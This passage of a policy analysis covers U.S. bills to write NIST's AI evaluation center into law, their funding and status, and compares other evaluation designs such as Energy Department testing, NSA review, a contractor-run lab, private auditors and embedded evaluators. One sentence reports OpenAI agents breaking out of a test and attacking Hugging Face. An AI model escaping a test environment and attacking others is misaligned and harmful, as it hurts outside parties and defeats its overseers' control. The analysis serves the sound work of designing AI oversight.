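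Congress would get a yearly report on the center's budget, its goals and how it measures them, and any staff shortages. The report would have to recommend ways to recruit people, including temporary assignments from companies. The bill included this idea a month before Kratsios proposed it to the committee as "tours of duty."

### The June 25 markup

The committee approved H.R. 9363 by 29 votes to 0. It adopted three amendments to the substitute by voice vote, according to the House Science Committee's record:

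- Foster's, on standards for AI agents;
- one from Foushee adding research on explainability and interpretability, which try to establish how a model arrives at its output;
- one from George Whitesides, a California Democrat, directing the center to evaluate and follow trends in autonomous AI research and development, in which AI systems do the work of AI researchers.

Whitesides's amendment may turn out to be the most important and the hardest to carry out. AI systems that do research mostly work inside the companies that build them, so the center could study them only if the companies chose to give it access.

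Members withdrew four other amendments. Foushee's, which would have added assessments of child safety, was the only proposal that would have taken the center clearly beyond security and technical research. The record does not include a reason for the withdrawal, but the Energy and Commerce Committee largely handles children's safety online, and adding it might have slowed the bill. Lofgren withdrew an amendment on appropriations and the reimbursement of loans. Obernolte withdrew one to raise the center's funding to $100 million a year and another to remove the limit of 15 experts. He acknowledged that the right number of experts was not yet clear.

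A member who withdraws an amendment still puts the subject on the record and sometimes gets a promise in return. The drawback of seeking unanimity was clearer on another bill, about measuring the energy and water that data centers use. Luz Rivas had planned an amendment on how this use affects nearby communities but did not offer it. She told the committee that the majority had "threatened to pull the bill" if she offered it, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science*. Babin replied that he encouraged debate but that nobody should assume the committee would take up an idea just because a member offered it.

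### Twenty million or a hundred million

Congress authorizes a funding ceiling and appropriates the money in separate decisions. The center has received appropriations without an authorization of its own. H.R. 9363 would authorize $20 million a year but would not appropriate any of it.

| Figure | Type | Amount per year | Fiscal years | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current funding | Appropriation | up to $10 million | 2026 | up to $10 million |
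| Administration's request | Request for an appropriation | $27 million | 2027 | $27 million |
| H.R. 9363 | Authorization | $20 million | 2027–2032 | $120 million |
| Obernolte's withdrawn amendment | Authorization | $100 million | 2027–2032, if it kept the bill's dates | $600 million |
| Obernolte-Trahan draft | Authorization | $100 million | 2027–2029 | $300 million |

The committee voted for a ceiling that is double the center's current funding but $7 million below what the Trump administration requested. Appropriators can exceed an authorization, but House rules let a member object when they do, unless the House waives the rule, as it often does.

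The $120 million total also might not be spent in full. If the president signed the bill this December, the section would expire in December 2031, less than three months into fiscal 2032, and the center would no longer exist to receive most of the last $20 million.

Obernolte withdrew his amendment because he lacked a reliable figure, but he still called $20 million "insufficient" for so many responsibilities. He expected to have a better idea of the right amount by the time the bill was ready for the House floor. Babin gave a more political reason. In his opening statement, published by the House Science Committee, he said he fully supported the increase and thought the center should perhaps get even more than the amendments proposed, but he wanted to authorize it "in a manner that does not undermine future progress on the bill".

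Babin's reason probably explains more. Obernolte had put $100 million a year in a draft of a larger bill only three weeks before the markup, so he did have a number in mind. A fivefold increase might have lost the bill votes among Republicans who want to cut spending, and the sponsors could try to raise the figure later. The annual report that might help them choose a figure depends on the bill becoming law.

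### Model documents and flaw reports

Two companion bills would give NIST other evaluation work. The READ AI Models Act, H.R. 6461, which passed the committee 35–0, would direct NIST to run a pilot program to develop templates and technical guidance for documenting how developers build, test and deploy a model. Developers could choose whether to use them.

Lofgren argued for the bill in *Ranking Member Lofgren's Opening Statement at Full Committee Markup* (2026), saying that documentation varies so widely that it is hard for consumers to compare models. Two developers' scores on the same benchmark may also not be comparable without the number of attempts, the computing budget and the safeguards in use, all of which a template could ask for. The committee also adopted an amendment from Daniel Webster, a Florida Republican, that bars foreign countries of concern from taking part.

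The AI Flaw Reporting and Security Enhancement Act, H.R. 9333, passed 29–0. Under the bill, NIST would set up a voluntary program, in consultation with the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, for reporting failures and weaknesses in AI systems. NIST would also develop common definitions and a national database. Lofgren compared this to the National Vulnerability Database, where NIST catalogs security flaws in ordinary software.

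The comparison is helpful but limited. An ordinary software flaw exists in particular versions of a program, and another expert can usually reproduce it. A jailbreak may succeed three times in ten, work on several companies' models and stop working after an unannounced update. An entry in an AI database would need to include how often the problem occurred and under what conditions, or nobody could tell whether a developer had fixed it.

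The database would also depend on developers' goodwill. If it had existed in July, OpenAI would not have been required to report that its agents had broken out of a test and attacked Hugging Face. Outsiders could have reported the incident, however, and a victim has more reason to do so than the developer.

The committee also approved Lofgren's Workforce for AI Trust Act, with an amendment by Foushee to support independent testing. The amendment covers only part of Chowdhury's 2023 request, which also included legal protection for independent testers.

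### The draft that would override state laws

On June 4, 2026, three weeks before the markup, Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a 269-page discussion draft of the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (U.S. House, 2026). Sponsors circulate a discussion draft for comment before they introduce a bill. The draft's first title covers both the center and rules for developers of frontier models.

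The center, which now asks companies for access, would gain a role in audits that H.R. 9363 does not give it. Large developers would have to publish plans for managing their models' risks and hire an independent organization to check whether they follow the plans. The center would certify these organizations and receive their audits, according to Cybersecurity Dive. Developers would also have to report critical safety incidents to the government.

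In return, the draft would block state laws on the development of frontier models for three years. States could still pass general laws that affect AI and could regulate models after release, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan ‘Great American AI Act’ draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*. For example, a state could not require a developer to follow a safety plan while training a model, but it could punish a company for using the finished model to defraud people.

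This override, called preemption, divides people who agree about the center. Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican who joined the draft, said that "a patchwork of fifty different state laws" would make it harder for American companies to compete with China. This argument is stronger for training than for uses of AI, because a developer cannot easily train one model under several sets of rules. The opposing argument is that state laws may be the only binding rules on frontier developers for some time, and that Congress would give them up before anyone knew whether the federal system worked. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that one safety group thought the plan did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, and that Trahan had already received considerable criticism over preemption.

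The House Democrats' commission on AI, chaired by Foushee, Lieu and Josh Gottheimer of New Jersey, did not support the draft, according to Nextgov's *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years* (2026). Two of the chairs do want to write the center into law. Foushee helped introduce H.R. 9363 two weeks later, and Lieu's own bill for the center, the U.S. House's *American Leadership in AI Act* (2026), dates from April. Obernolte could therefore get their votes for a bill that only codifies the center but, at least in June, not for one that also preempts state laws.

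He still has a reason to combine them. Preemption has trouble passing on its own. The Senate blocked it in July 2025, and negotiators left it out of that year's defense bill despite President Trump's support, as MeriTalk reported. A popular center and new duties for developers might persuade some Democrats to accept preemption. If Congress approves the center first, supporters of preemption have less to offer those Democrats.

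In July, Obernolte, Trahan and others took the rules for developers out of the draft and introduced them separately as the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, according to *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (Baeza Garcia, 2026). The bill would set developers' duties, including audits and incident reports, according to their size. It would also set "uniform national standards" to avoid differing state rules, according to *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (Ripon Advance, 2026). Splitting the draft therefore did not remove the dispute over state rules.

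### Where the bills stand in December 2026

None of these bills has become law. On September 17, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported that none of the 11 had reached the House floor. There is no sign that the Science Committee's bills have moved since.

| Measure | What it would do for evaluation | Last known step |
|---|---|---|
| H.R. 9363, AI Security and Innovation Act | Write the center into law | Committee approval, June 25 |
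| H.R. 6461, READ AI Models Act | Templates for documenting models | Committee approval, June 25 |
| H.R. 9333, AI Flaw Reporting and Security Enhancement Act | Database of AI flaws | Committee approval, June 25 |
| American Leadership in AI Act (Lieu) | Write the center into law, with other measures | Introduced in the House, April |
| Great American AI Act (Obernolte and Trahan) | Center, audits and preemption | Discussion draft, June 4 |
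| H.R. 9925, FRONTIER Act | Audits and incident reports | Introduced in the House, July 23 |
| S. 3952, Future of AI Innovation Act | Center, consortium and testbeds | Introduced in the Senate, February 26 |
| Fiscal 2027 defense authorization | Possible vehicle for the center | House text of December 8 |
| Fiscal 2027 spending bill for NIST | Money for the center | House committee approval, May 13; stopgap to December 11 |

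The Senate's version, the *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2026* (U.S. Senate, 2026), would keep most of the work voluntary, like H.R. 9363. According to congress.wiki's unofficial summary (2026), it would add a consortium of outside groups and a program of shared AI testing facilities, and extend through 2035 NIST's authority to hire technical experts. The House and Senate would have to agree on one text before the president could sign it.

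A bill with a unanimous committee vote can move quickly. House leaders could bring up H.R. 9363 under a procedure that limits debate to 40 minutes, bars floor amendments and requires a two-thirds vote. The Senate could then pass it without a recorded vote if no senator objected. But one objection can use up days that the Senate does not have in December.

The other route is to attach the bill to one that Congress has to pass. For this reason, Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026), in *The NDAA*, call the annual defense authorization an important opportunity for AI legislation. They count nearly two dozen AI provisions in last year's. The 2020 Act became law this way. By mid-October the House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each passed a version for fiscal 2027, according to Cooper and Burke (2026), in *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*.

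The December 8 text of the U.S. House's *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) has nine divisions. Bills on water projects, forests and the State Department each got their own division, but the Science Committee's AI bills did not. A short section on the center would fit in the last division, which covers "other matters", but it is unclear whether negotiators included one.

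A spending bill could give the center money and instructions for a year without settling its legal status. Congress is late with those bills as well. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Making appropriations for the Department of Defense* (2026) was still a draft for the committee's own use on November 15. The center's funding will probably stay near $10 million a year until Congress passes either NIST's spending bill or another stopgap with an exception for the center.

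### The next Congress

The 119th Congress ends on January 3, 2027, and any bill that has not passed both chambers by then will expire. A sponsor can reintroduce the same text, but the new bill gets a new number and has to go back through committee, even if the earlier vote was unanimous. The testimony remains available, so the committee could mark up the new bill without holding another hearing.

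Starting over can still take a long time. Obernolte took more than 17 months to introduce H.R. 9363 after the 2024 bill expired. Another delay of that length would leave the center without its own law until mid-2028.

Democrats won the House in November, and Lofgren is in line to chair the committee. Before the election, she said the administration had "taken a sledgehammer to the foundation of science research" and that Congress would have to try to rebuild it. *Democrats Outline Priorities for Next Congress’ House Science Committee* (Daniel, 2026) reports that committee Democrats hoped to reverse the damage to science agencies while still working on bipartisan priorities.

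The center should qualify as one of those priorities. Lofgren co-sponsored the 2024 bill, called this year's bill "critical legislation," and would have voted for $100 million a year. Preemption looks less likely to pass the House, given the Democratic commission's response in June. A new bill for the center might therefore provide more money and place no limits on the states. It would still have to pass the Senate and be signed by a president whose science adviser has not said whether he wants the center written into law.

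## Ways to organize government evaluation of AI

Congress will probably have to start again on the center in January, so members could ask whether an office at NIST is the best place to evaluate AI. There are at least four alternatives: required testing at the Energy Department, review led by security agencies, a laboratory run by a contractor, and private auditors who follow government standards. Review led by security agencies already exists, as does a loose version of private auditing.

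A hypothetical case makes the five approaches easier to compare. A developer has finished training a closed model and plans to release it in 30 days. In the company's own tests, the model was much better at hacking than its predecessor. It may also be useful to someone working with dangerous viruses, but the company does not have the biologists to be sure.

### A civilian center written into law

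Under a law like H.R. 9363, the developer would decide whether to show the model to the center. If the developer shared it on the first day, the center could probably finish its automated hacking tests well before the release. The virus question would take longer because the center would have to borrow biologists from other agencies. The center could not delay the release, but the developer would see the results, the director could send them to the White House, and the public might get a report later.

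Transformer reports that the center is widely credited with some of the strongest technical talent in Washington, including Paul Christiano, who used to lead OpenAI's work on alignment (getting models to do what people intend). Hiring more people like him is hard because AI companies pay much more. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration’s AI Agenda*, new PhDs who join AI companies often receive twice the pay cap that applies to most government workers, and senior researchers receive at least five times the cap. The cap is roughly $200,000 a year. H.R. 9363 would let the center pay 15 experts a little under $300,000 each, which is still less than many new PhDs earn at AI companies.

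A center like this can also do excellent work that has little effect on government decisions. In June its staff seem to have tested one of Anthropic's models days before the company had to take it offline, and its director at the time, Chris Fall, reportedly received a briefing on what the model could do. Transformer concluded that the evaluations had little influence on the decision, which came out of a struggle among officials and business leaders with access to the president. H.R. 9363 would at least include the director in such discussions, though the other participants could still ignore the director's advice.

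Some members have considered moving the center out of NIST. Transformer reports that H.R. 9363 calls for a study of moving it to another part of Commerce or to a separate agency within the department. Lawmakers have also discussed the Energy, Defense and State Departments as alternatives. The argument for leaving Commerce is that the department exists to promote economic growth, which can conflict with finding fault in American products. That is a fair worry, but Energy does research with the companies being evaluated and Defense buys their models, so moving the center to either might only replace one conflict with another.

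### The British institute

Britain's AI Security Institute is the closest existing equivalent to a larger version of the center. It is a civilian government office with no regulatory power, and it tests models with their developers' agreement.

The Associated Press put the center's budget at about an eighth of the British institute's, while Transformer reported that the institute had almost six times the center's funding. The two figures are probably compatible. Congress appropriated $10 million for the center this year, and the center also has a $10 million loan, spread over two years, from a federal fund for modernizing agencies' technology. Transformer adds half of the loan to the appropriation, for a total of $15 million. Eight times $10 million is $80 million, and six times $15 million is $90 million, so both comparisons suggest a British budget of between $80 million and $90 million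 a year.

The difference in funding dates from 2023, when the British government set aside an initial £100 million for the team that became the institute. The American center's loan is a poor way to make up the difference, because an agency normally has to repay at least some of such a loan.

The institute has more than three times the center's staff, according to Transformer. It also has almost six times the money, so it can spend a little under twice as much per person on salaries, computing or outside research.

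The British institute is also better connected within government. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, advises the prime minister on AI, and a former chief AI officer of GCHQ, Britain's communications intelligence agency, became its interim director. The institute works with the National Cyber Security Centre, and its findings inform regulation. Britain has kept its civilian tester close to its security agencies, whereas President Trump's June order gave U.S. security agencies a separate review.

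Microsoft reached agreements with both offices on the same day in May, and the newsletter Superintelligence described the British agreement as deliberately broader. This suggests that a company will accept a fairly demanding voluntary arrangement, though a single agreement is weak evidence.

The British example is a good counterexample to the claim that a center without legal power is bound to be ignored, but it does not show that money alone would fix the American center. A larger budget would pay for more biologists and computing, but it would not make a treasury secretary or a chief of staff read the results. The British institute is also vulnerable because most of the leading developers are American, so it depends on the goodwill of foreign companies. In the invented case, it could test the model during the same 30 days and share the findings with the American center, but it could not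 delay the release.

### Required testing at the Energy Department

Senators Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, would take the choice away from developers. In Senator Hawley's office's *Hawley, Blumenthal Introduce Bipartisan AI Evaluation Legislation to Put Americans First* (2025), the argument for doing so is that the risks of the technology are growing "unchecked and underreported". Their bill is S. 2938, the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025). Its main terms are:

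- the Energy Department would start a testing program within 90 days;
- every developer of a model trained with more than 10^26 operations, the threshold Jason Matheny suggested to the Science Committee in 2023, would have to take part;
- developers would have to hand over, on request, a model's code, its training data and its weights (the numbers a model learns in training, which are enough to run a copy of it);
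- nobody could release such a model, even as a free download, without complying;
- violators would pay at least $1 million a day.

The duty to take part starts early because the bill defines a developer to include anyone who takes steps to start a training run. With 30 days remaining, the department might already have known about the model for months. The bill would probably also cover models that a company uses only internally, which the center can examine only by invitation.

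Under the bill, the department would test how likely a model was to cause an "adverse AI incident" and give the developer a formal report. The bill sets no standard that the model must meet to pass. Even if the report confirmed that the model could help someone make a virus, nothing in the bill would let the department reject it for that reason.

The department could still delay the release. A developer must comply with the duty to participate before it releases a model, but the bill does not define when participation is complete or set a deadline for the department's tests. The developer could argue that it had complied once it handed everything over, and the department could answer that participation lasts until testing ends. Most companies would probably wait rather than risk the fine. The largest might not, since the fine for a year of violations could be as low as $365 million, although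 the bill sets no maximum.

The testing would be classified, so few people would see the results. Within 360 days, Congress would receive a plan for federal oversight with a summary of the test results, followed by yearly updates. The bill does not require a public version.

Testers would also have trouble applying the definitions. Adverse incidents include deception by a model, threats to critical infrastructure and significant erosion of "healthy labor markets". The national laboratories have expertise in infrastructure but not in labor markets. A "loss-of-control scenario" includes any case in which a system behaves contrary to its instructions. Taken literally, that covers a chatbot that writes four paragraphs when the user asked for three, and testers who counted such cases would record frequent failures in every model.

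*Review* (2025), from the blog Chemical Facility Security News, called the combination of compulsory disclosure and fines a de facto regulatory scheme and noted that the bill provides no new money. The lack of money seems the more serious problem. The law would apply to every large developer at once, while the department's scientists and computers already have other work. An underfunded office with no deadline could delay a model for months even if no one had judged it dangerous.

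Supporters have a decent answer to the charge that the bill is regulation. It separates the duty to give access from any judgment about what is safe, which suits a field whose tests are still poor. The program would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it, and its results would help Congress decide on permanent rules. Those rules could be drastic, since the department would also have to draft options for controlling superintelligence, up to nationalization. Congress could solve the problem of delay by setting a deadline and appropriating money.

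The Senate referred the bill to the Commerce Committee on September 29, 2025, the day senators introduced it, and LegisLetter's *S. 2938* still listed the referral as the latest action in mid-2026. There is no sign that the committee has taken it up since, so it will expire in January. In the House, the Science Committee could claim jurisdiction over the testing program but probably not over the ban on release.

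### Review led by security agencies

Under Executive Order 14409, a developer could offer a model for security review if the model's hacking ability was above a secret threshold. Government agencies would have up to 30 days with the model before trusted partners, such as power companies, got access.

How long the agencies have with the model depends on when those 30 days fall. If the developer wants its partners to have the model ten days before the public does, the agencies get 20 days. *The White House AI Framework Is Voluntary* (Goryachev, 2026) describes the window as 30 days before public release, which would give them longer. The order counts back from the release to partners, but the framework that puts it into practice is secret, so outsiders cannot be sure which version the companies received. Goryachev reports that the White House went over the framework in early August with Anthropic,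 Google, OpenAI and Meta. Meta had no known agreement with the center in May, so the security review may cover a company that the center does not.

The NSA would probably give the best answer available on hacking but none on viruses, so the developer would have to take that question to the center or leave it unanswered. The agencies and the developer would see the results. The order gives nobody the power to delay a release, but after the export controls on Anthropic in June, a developer might treat a request to wait as an instruction.

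The NSA has a conflict of interest that the other testers lack. It breaks into foreign computers as well as protecting American ones, and a model that finds unknown software flaws is useful for both. The agency might prefer to keep such a model out of other people's hands, or be slow to report a flaw that it would like to use. Supporters of the agency's role can reply that it has managed the same conflict for decades with ordinary software, where the government has a process for deciding which flaws to disclose, and that a tester with no experience of attacks would miss the most important ones. Both points are reasonable, but someone outside the agency should still check its work.

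The outside assessors Liu suggested in the Federation of American Scientists paper would come from research centers the Defense Department already uses, including MIT's Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute. The centers' agreements with the government restrict outside work, so they do not depend on funding from the developers whose models they would assess. Cleared agencies would still make the final decision, as they do when the government approves cloud services for its own use. Thirty days leaves little time for another layer of review, so the centers would do better to check the test and its threshold in advance than to recheck every model.

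### A laboratory run by a contractor

Liu is referring to federally funded research and development centers, or FFRDCs. A university, nonprofit or company runs each center for a government agency under a long contract, and the staff are not civil servants. The best known is probably the Jet Propulsion Laboratory, which Caltech runs for NASA. NASA sets the goals, and the laboratory works out how to reach them and builds the spacecraft.

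The Federation of American Scientists wants the Commerce Department to sponsor a National AI Laboratory. It would develop ways to measure AI models, evaluate American and foreign ones, look for security weaknesses, and advise on export controls. A prototype with a few dozen researchers and support staff might cost a few tens of millions of dollars a year. The Federation compares the full version to the Software Engineering Institute, which has a staff of about 700 and a budget of about $130 million.

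An FFRDC is attractive because it can recruit outside the civil service rules and so offer higher pay, but it still needs the money to do so. A laboratory with a budget of $130 million and 700 people would have about $186,000 per person to cover computers, buildings and travel as well as salaries. It could not pay most of its researchers anything close to what industry does. A hundred senior researchers at $1 million each would use up more than three-quarters of the budget.

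The Federation also argues that many industry researchers have little freedom to publish or to choose their problems, and that some have taken much lower salaries at universities to get it. A government laboratory could offer the same freedom, along with access to important models. This would probably attract some excellent people, but it depends on the laboratory being able to publish, and the administration that paused the center's reports in June could also pause the laboratory's.

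In the invented case, the laboratory would get the model through Commerce's agreement with the developer and do the testing itself. It would report to Commerce, which would decide what to tell the public. The laboratory could not delay the release. Its staff could include experts in both hacking and biology, so it might answer both questions in time, while the center and the NSA might not.

The laboratory does not exist, however, and recent FFRDCs have taken about 18 months to set up. Commerce published the first notice for its only current one, on cybersecurity, in April 2013 and awarded the contract in September 2014. If the department gave notice for the AI laboratory in January 2027, it might open in mid-2028, by which time developers would have released several more generations of models. Commerce would also have to show that no existing source could meet the need. The Federation argues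 that the existing centers concentrate on defense, cybersecurity or scientific discovery and do not comprehensively evaluate frontier models, but an official could ask why one of them should not take on the job.

FFRDCs also have a mixed record. The Federation's own paper mentions centers that drifted beyond their missions, agencies that renewed contracts without properly considering alternatives, and an Energy Department that moved from loose supervision toward what some saw as micromanagement. A contractor that depends on one sponsor has good reason not to embarrass it, so the design is better at limiting industry influence than at resisting political pressure. Longer contracts and a written right to publish would help. The Federation also recommends that the sponsor set the research objectives and the laboratory choose the methods.

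### Private auditors and the White House Accord

Government could also leave the testing to private firms and only set the standard and check the firms. The United States has adopted private testing without the government standard.

On September 29, 2026, President Trump and executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes its four layers. A developer should have internal controls that monitor what its models can do and whether they stay within bounds. An internal team should check that the controls work. An independent outside auditor or evaluator should also check them. An independent committee of the board should receive the reports and make sure the company fixes the problems.

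The Accord creates no legal duties. Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that Trump called it "morally binding" and praised the companies for policing themselves. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called it only "a start", and the Accord leaves room for later laws.

On December 3 the companies and the White House added dates, which Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, sets out:

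| Deadline | What each company should do |
|---|---|
| December 31, 2026 | Form an internal team and hire an outside auditor |
| December 31, 2026 | Announce a plan and timeline for technical controls |
| January 31, 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for the controls |
| January 31, 2027 | Hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance |

The companies will only "aim" to hold the board meeting by then, according to the White House statement in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters report. Stan points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing.

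The deadlines are also in an odd order, because a company has to hire its auditor a month before it has to have any standards for the auditor to apply. Each company can write these internal standards itself, so an audit can show that a company met its own minimum but not that the minimum is high enough. None of the reported commitments gives NIST or its center a role in setting a minimum.

An evaluation measures the model, while an audit of controls establishes whether the company did what it was supposed to do. In the hypothetical case, the auditor could correctly report that the company had run its virus test on schedule and filed the results, but never learn whether the model was dangerous. The report would go to the board committee, and only the company could delay the release.

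### Who accredits and pays the auditor

Accreditation means that an outside body has checked an auditor's competence and independence. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, complains that the Accord does not define who may do an assessment, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two companies could therefore meet the same commitment with audits of very different quality, and a firm could audit controls it had helped to design. Desai runs a company that sells accredited AI assessments and would gain from a stricter rule, but she is right about the gap. She also argues that a good audit needs both experts who understand how models behave and experts who know how to examine a company's controls and evidence, and that neither group can simply do the other's job.

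NIST already accredits private laboratories to test encryption products. A manufacturer pays one of these laboratories to test its product against a federal standard, and NIST and its Canadian partner review the laboratory's report before issuing a certificate. Manufacturers take part because federal agencies need certified products to protect sensitive information. A small government staff can oversee a lot of testing this way.

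AI would be harder to certify. Certificates for encryption products have often taken many months, which is too long for a model due out in 30 days. The encryption standard is also precise enough that two competent laboratories should usually reach the same answer. Nobody has written an equally precise standard for whether a chatbot gives dangerous help with a virus.

Who pays the auditor matters because a developer that chooses and pays its own can switch to a more agreeable one the next year. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), by Esther Duflo and colleagues, describes a two-year experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. For some factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and rechecked a sample of their readings. These auditors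 reported much more truthfully than those the factories had picked and paid themselves, and the factories they audited then polluted less. Because the researchers made several changes at once, the results suggest that the combination works but do not isolate the effect of payment.

AI developers could likewise pay into a common fund, and the center could assign auditors at random and repeat some of their tests. The main obstacle is that few organizations can test a frontier model, so the center would have few auditors to choose from.

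### Evaluators inside the companies

Two developers have gone further than the Accord. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had given a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, access similar to an employee's. The six evaluators have company equipment and workspace, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports but can require it to redact some sensitive findings. OpenAI followed in mid-November, announcing agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026). The four groups can publish independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

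An embedded evaluator has a big advantage when time is short. With 30 days left, it might already have watched the model through training and talked to the engineers who were worried about viruses. A government tester who received the model on the first of those 30 days would still be learning how to run it.

*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) concludes that it is not. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and it works from a research center that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that an accountant with such ties would have to withdraw from an audit, that METR has too few people for the task, and that Anthropic can end the access at any time. Amodei had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors stationed inside banks, but those supervisors work for the government and a bank cannot remove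 them.

METR's record since then is better than one would expect from that argument. In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR read the private version of the report and calculated that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. An evaluator that was merely friendly would not have objected to the wording. But Brinsa also complains that the public got METR's verdict without most of the evidence, and readers still have to trust METR as they previously had to trust Anthropic.

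How to pay for evaluation is the other open question. In *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Anthropic said that it and Accenture, a large consulting firm, each expected to invest at least $1 billion over five years to build up embedded evaluation. Anthropic's share would average at least $200 million a year, or 20 times what Congress appropriates for the center. The company also acknowledged that there were no standards yet for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report, and no settled way to pay for them.

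Anthropic wants its evaluators to hold no shares in the company and not to depend on it. Accenture is large enough to survive without Anthropic, but it also helps businesses adopt AI, so it benefits commercially if the models it evaluates look safe enough to buy. Each developer currently decides which of these interests matter, but a government standard could require evaluators to disclose them.

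### Which designs fit together

The table compares the designs as their sponsors have proposed them, or as they work now. The entries on independence are judgments.

| | Center at NIST | Energy Department | Security agencies | FFRDC | Private auditors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Access to models** | By agreement | Required, including weights on request | By agreement, up to 30 days | Through Commerce's agreements | Whatever the developer grants |
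| **Staff and pay** | Small and strong; up to 15 better-paid experts | Many scientists, few known AI testers | Strong on hacking | Free of civil service pay limits, if it has the money | Can match industry pay; few qualified firms |
| **Classified expertise** | Borrowed | Strong, especially nuclear | Strong, especially hacking | Possible, with clearances | Limited |
| **Independence from politics** | Weak | Weak | Weak | Moderate | Fairly strong |
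| **Independence from industry** | Fairly strong | Moderate, as a research partner | Strong | Strong | Weak if the developer chooses and pays |
| **Publication** | Optional | Yearly summary to Congress | None so far | Up to Commerce | Up to the developer, in part |
| **Legal power** | None | Ban on release without taking part | None in the order itself | None | None under the Accord |
| **Yearly public cost** | $20 million in H.R. 9363 | No figure | Existing budgets | Tens of millions to about $130 million | Low; companies pay |

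The center and an FFRDC would be easy to combine. The Federation of American Scientists suggests that an expanded center coordinate standards and supervise the FFRDC, which would do most of the research. The center would need to grow first, since a sponsor that knows less than its contractor cannot supervise it well. A foundation for NIST could add private donations, but donations from AI developers would again raise the question of who pays.

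Private auditors need a public body to license them. According to Transformer, the draft Great American AI Act would move the center out of NIST and give it this job. Developers would not have to follow their auditors' recommendations. The center should also keep testing some models itself, because otherwise it could not tell whether an auditor's favorable report was right.

Congress could require developers to give access under any of these arrangements. S. 2938 assigns both the participation requirement and the testing to one department, but a law could instead require developers to give access to the center, which would pass nuclear questions to the Energy Department and hacking questions to the NSA. Developers would then also have a single office to deal with. Otherwise, the developer in the hypothetical case might spend its 30 days answering the center, the NSA, the Energy Department,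 the British institute and its own auditor.

Other parts conflict. H.R. 9363 would prevent governments from regulating a company with information it gave the center. Congress could not easily keep that protection if the center also enforced rules on audits. S. 2938 would select models by computing power and the security review would select them by hacking ability, so a small model that is good at biology could fall outside both.

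A combined system might handle the invented model as follows. The developer gives the center access on the first day, as the law requires. NSA staff test the model's hacking ability, biologists from the national laboratories test its advice on viruses, and the center combines the findings by the 21st day, a deadline that binds the government. The developer then has nine days to respond in writing. It can release the model on time unless the virus tests have found a serious problem, in which case a named official can delay the release for a short, fixed period while the developer fixes it. The developer can appeal. Its auditor later checks whether the fixes work, and the center publishes a summary that leaves out anything an attacker could use.

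No pending bill would set up exactly this system. The power to hold back a release would be the hardest part to pass and has the least scientific support, so Congress could begin with the access and the deadlines.

The shortage of testers would limit any combination of these approaches. METR already works inside both Anthropic and OpenAI. An FFRDC that hired 50 good testers away from the center and the nonprofits would add very little to the country's ability to test AI.
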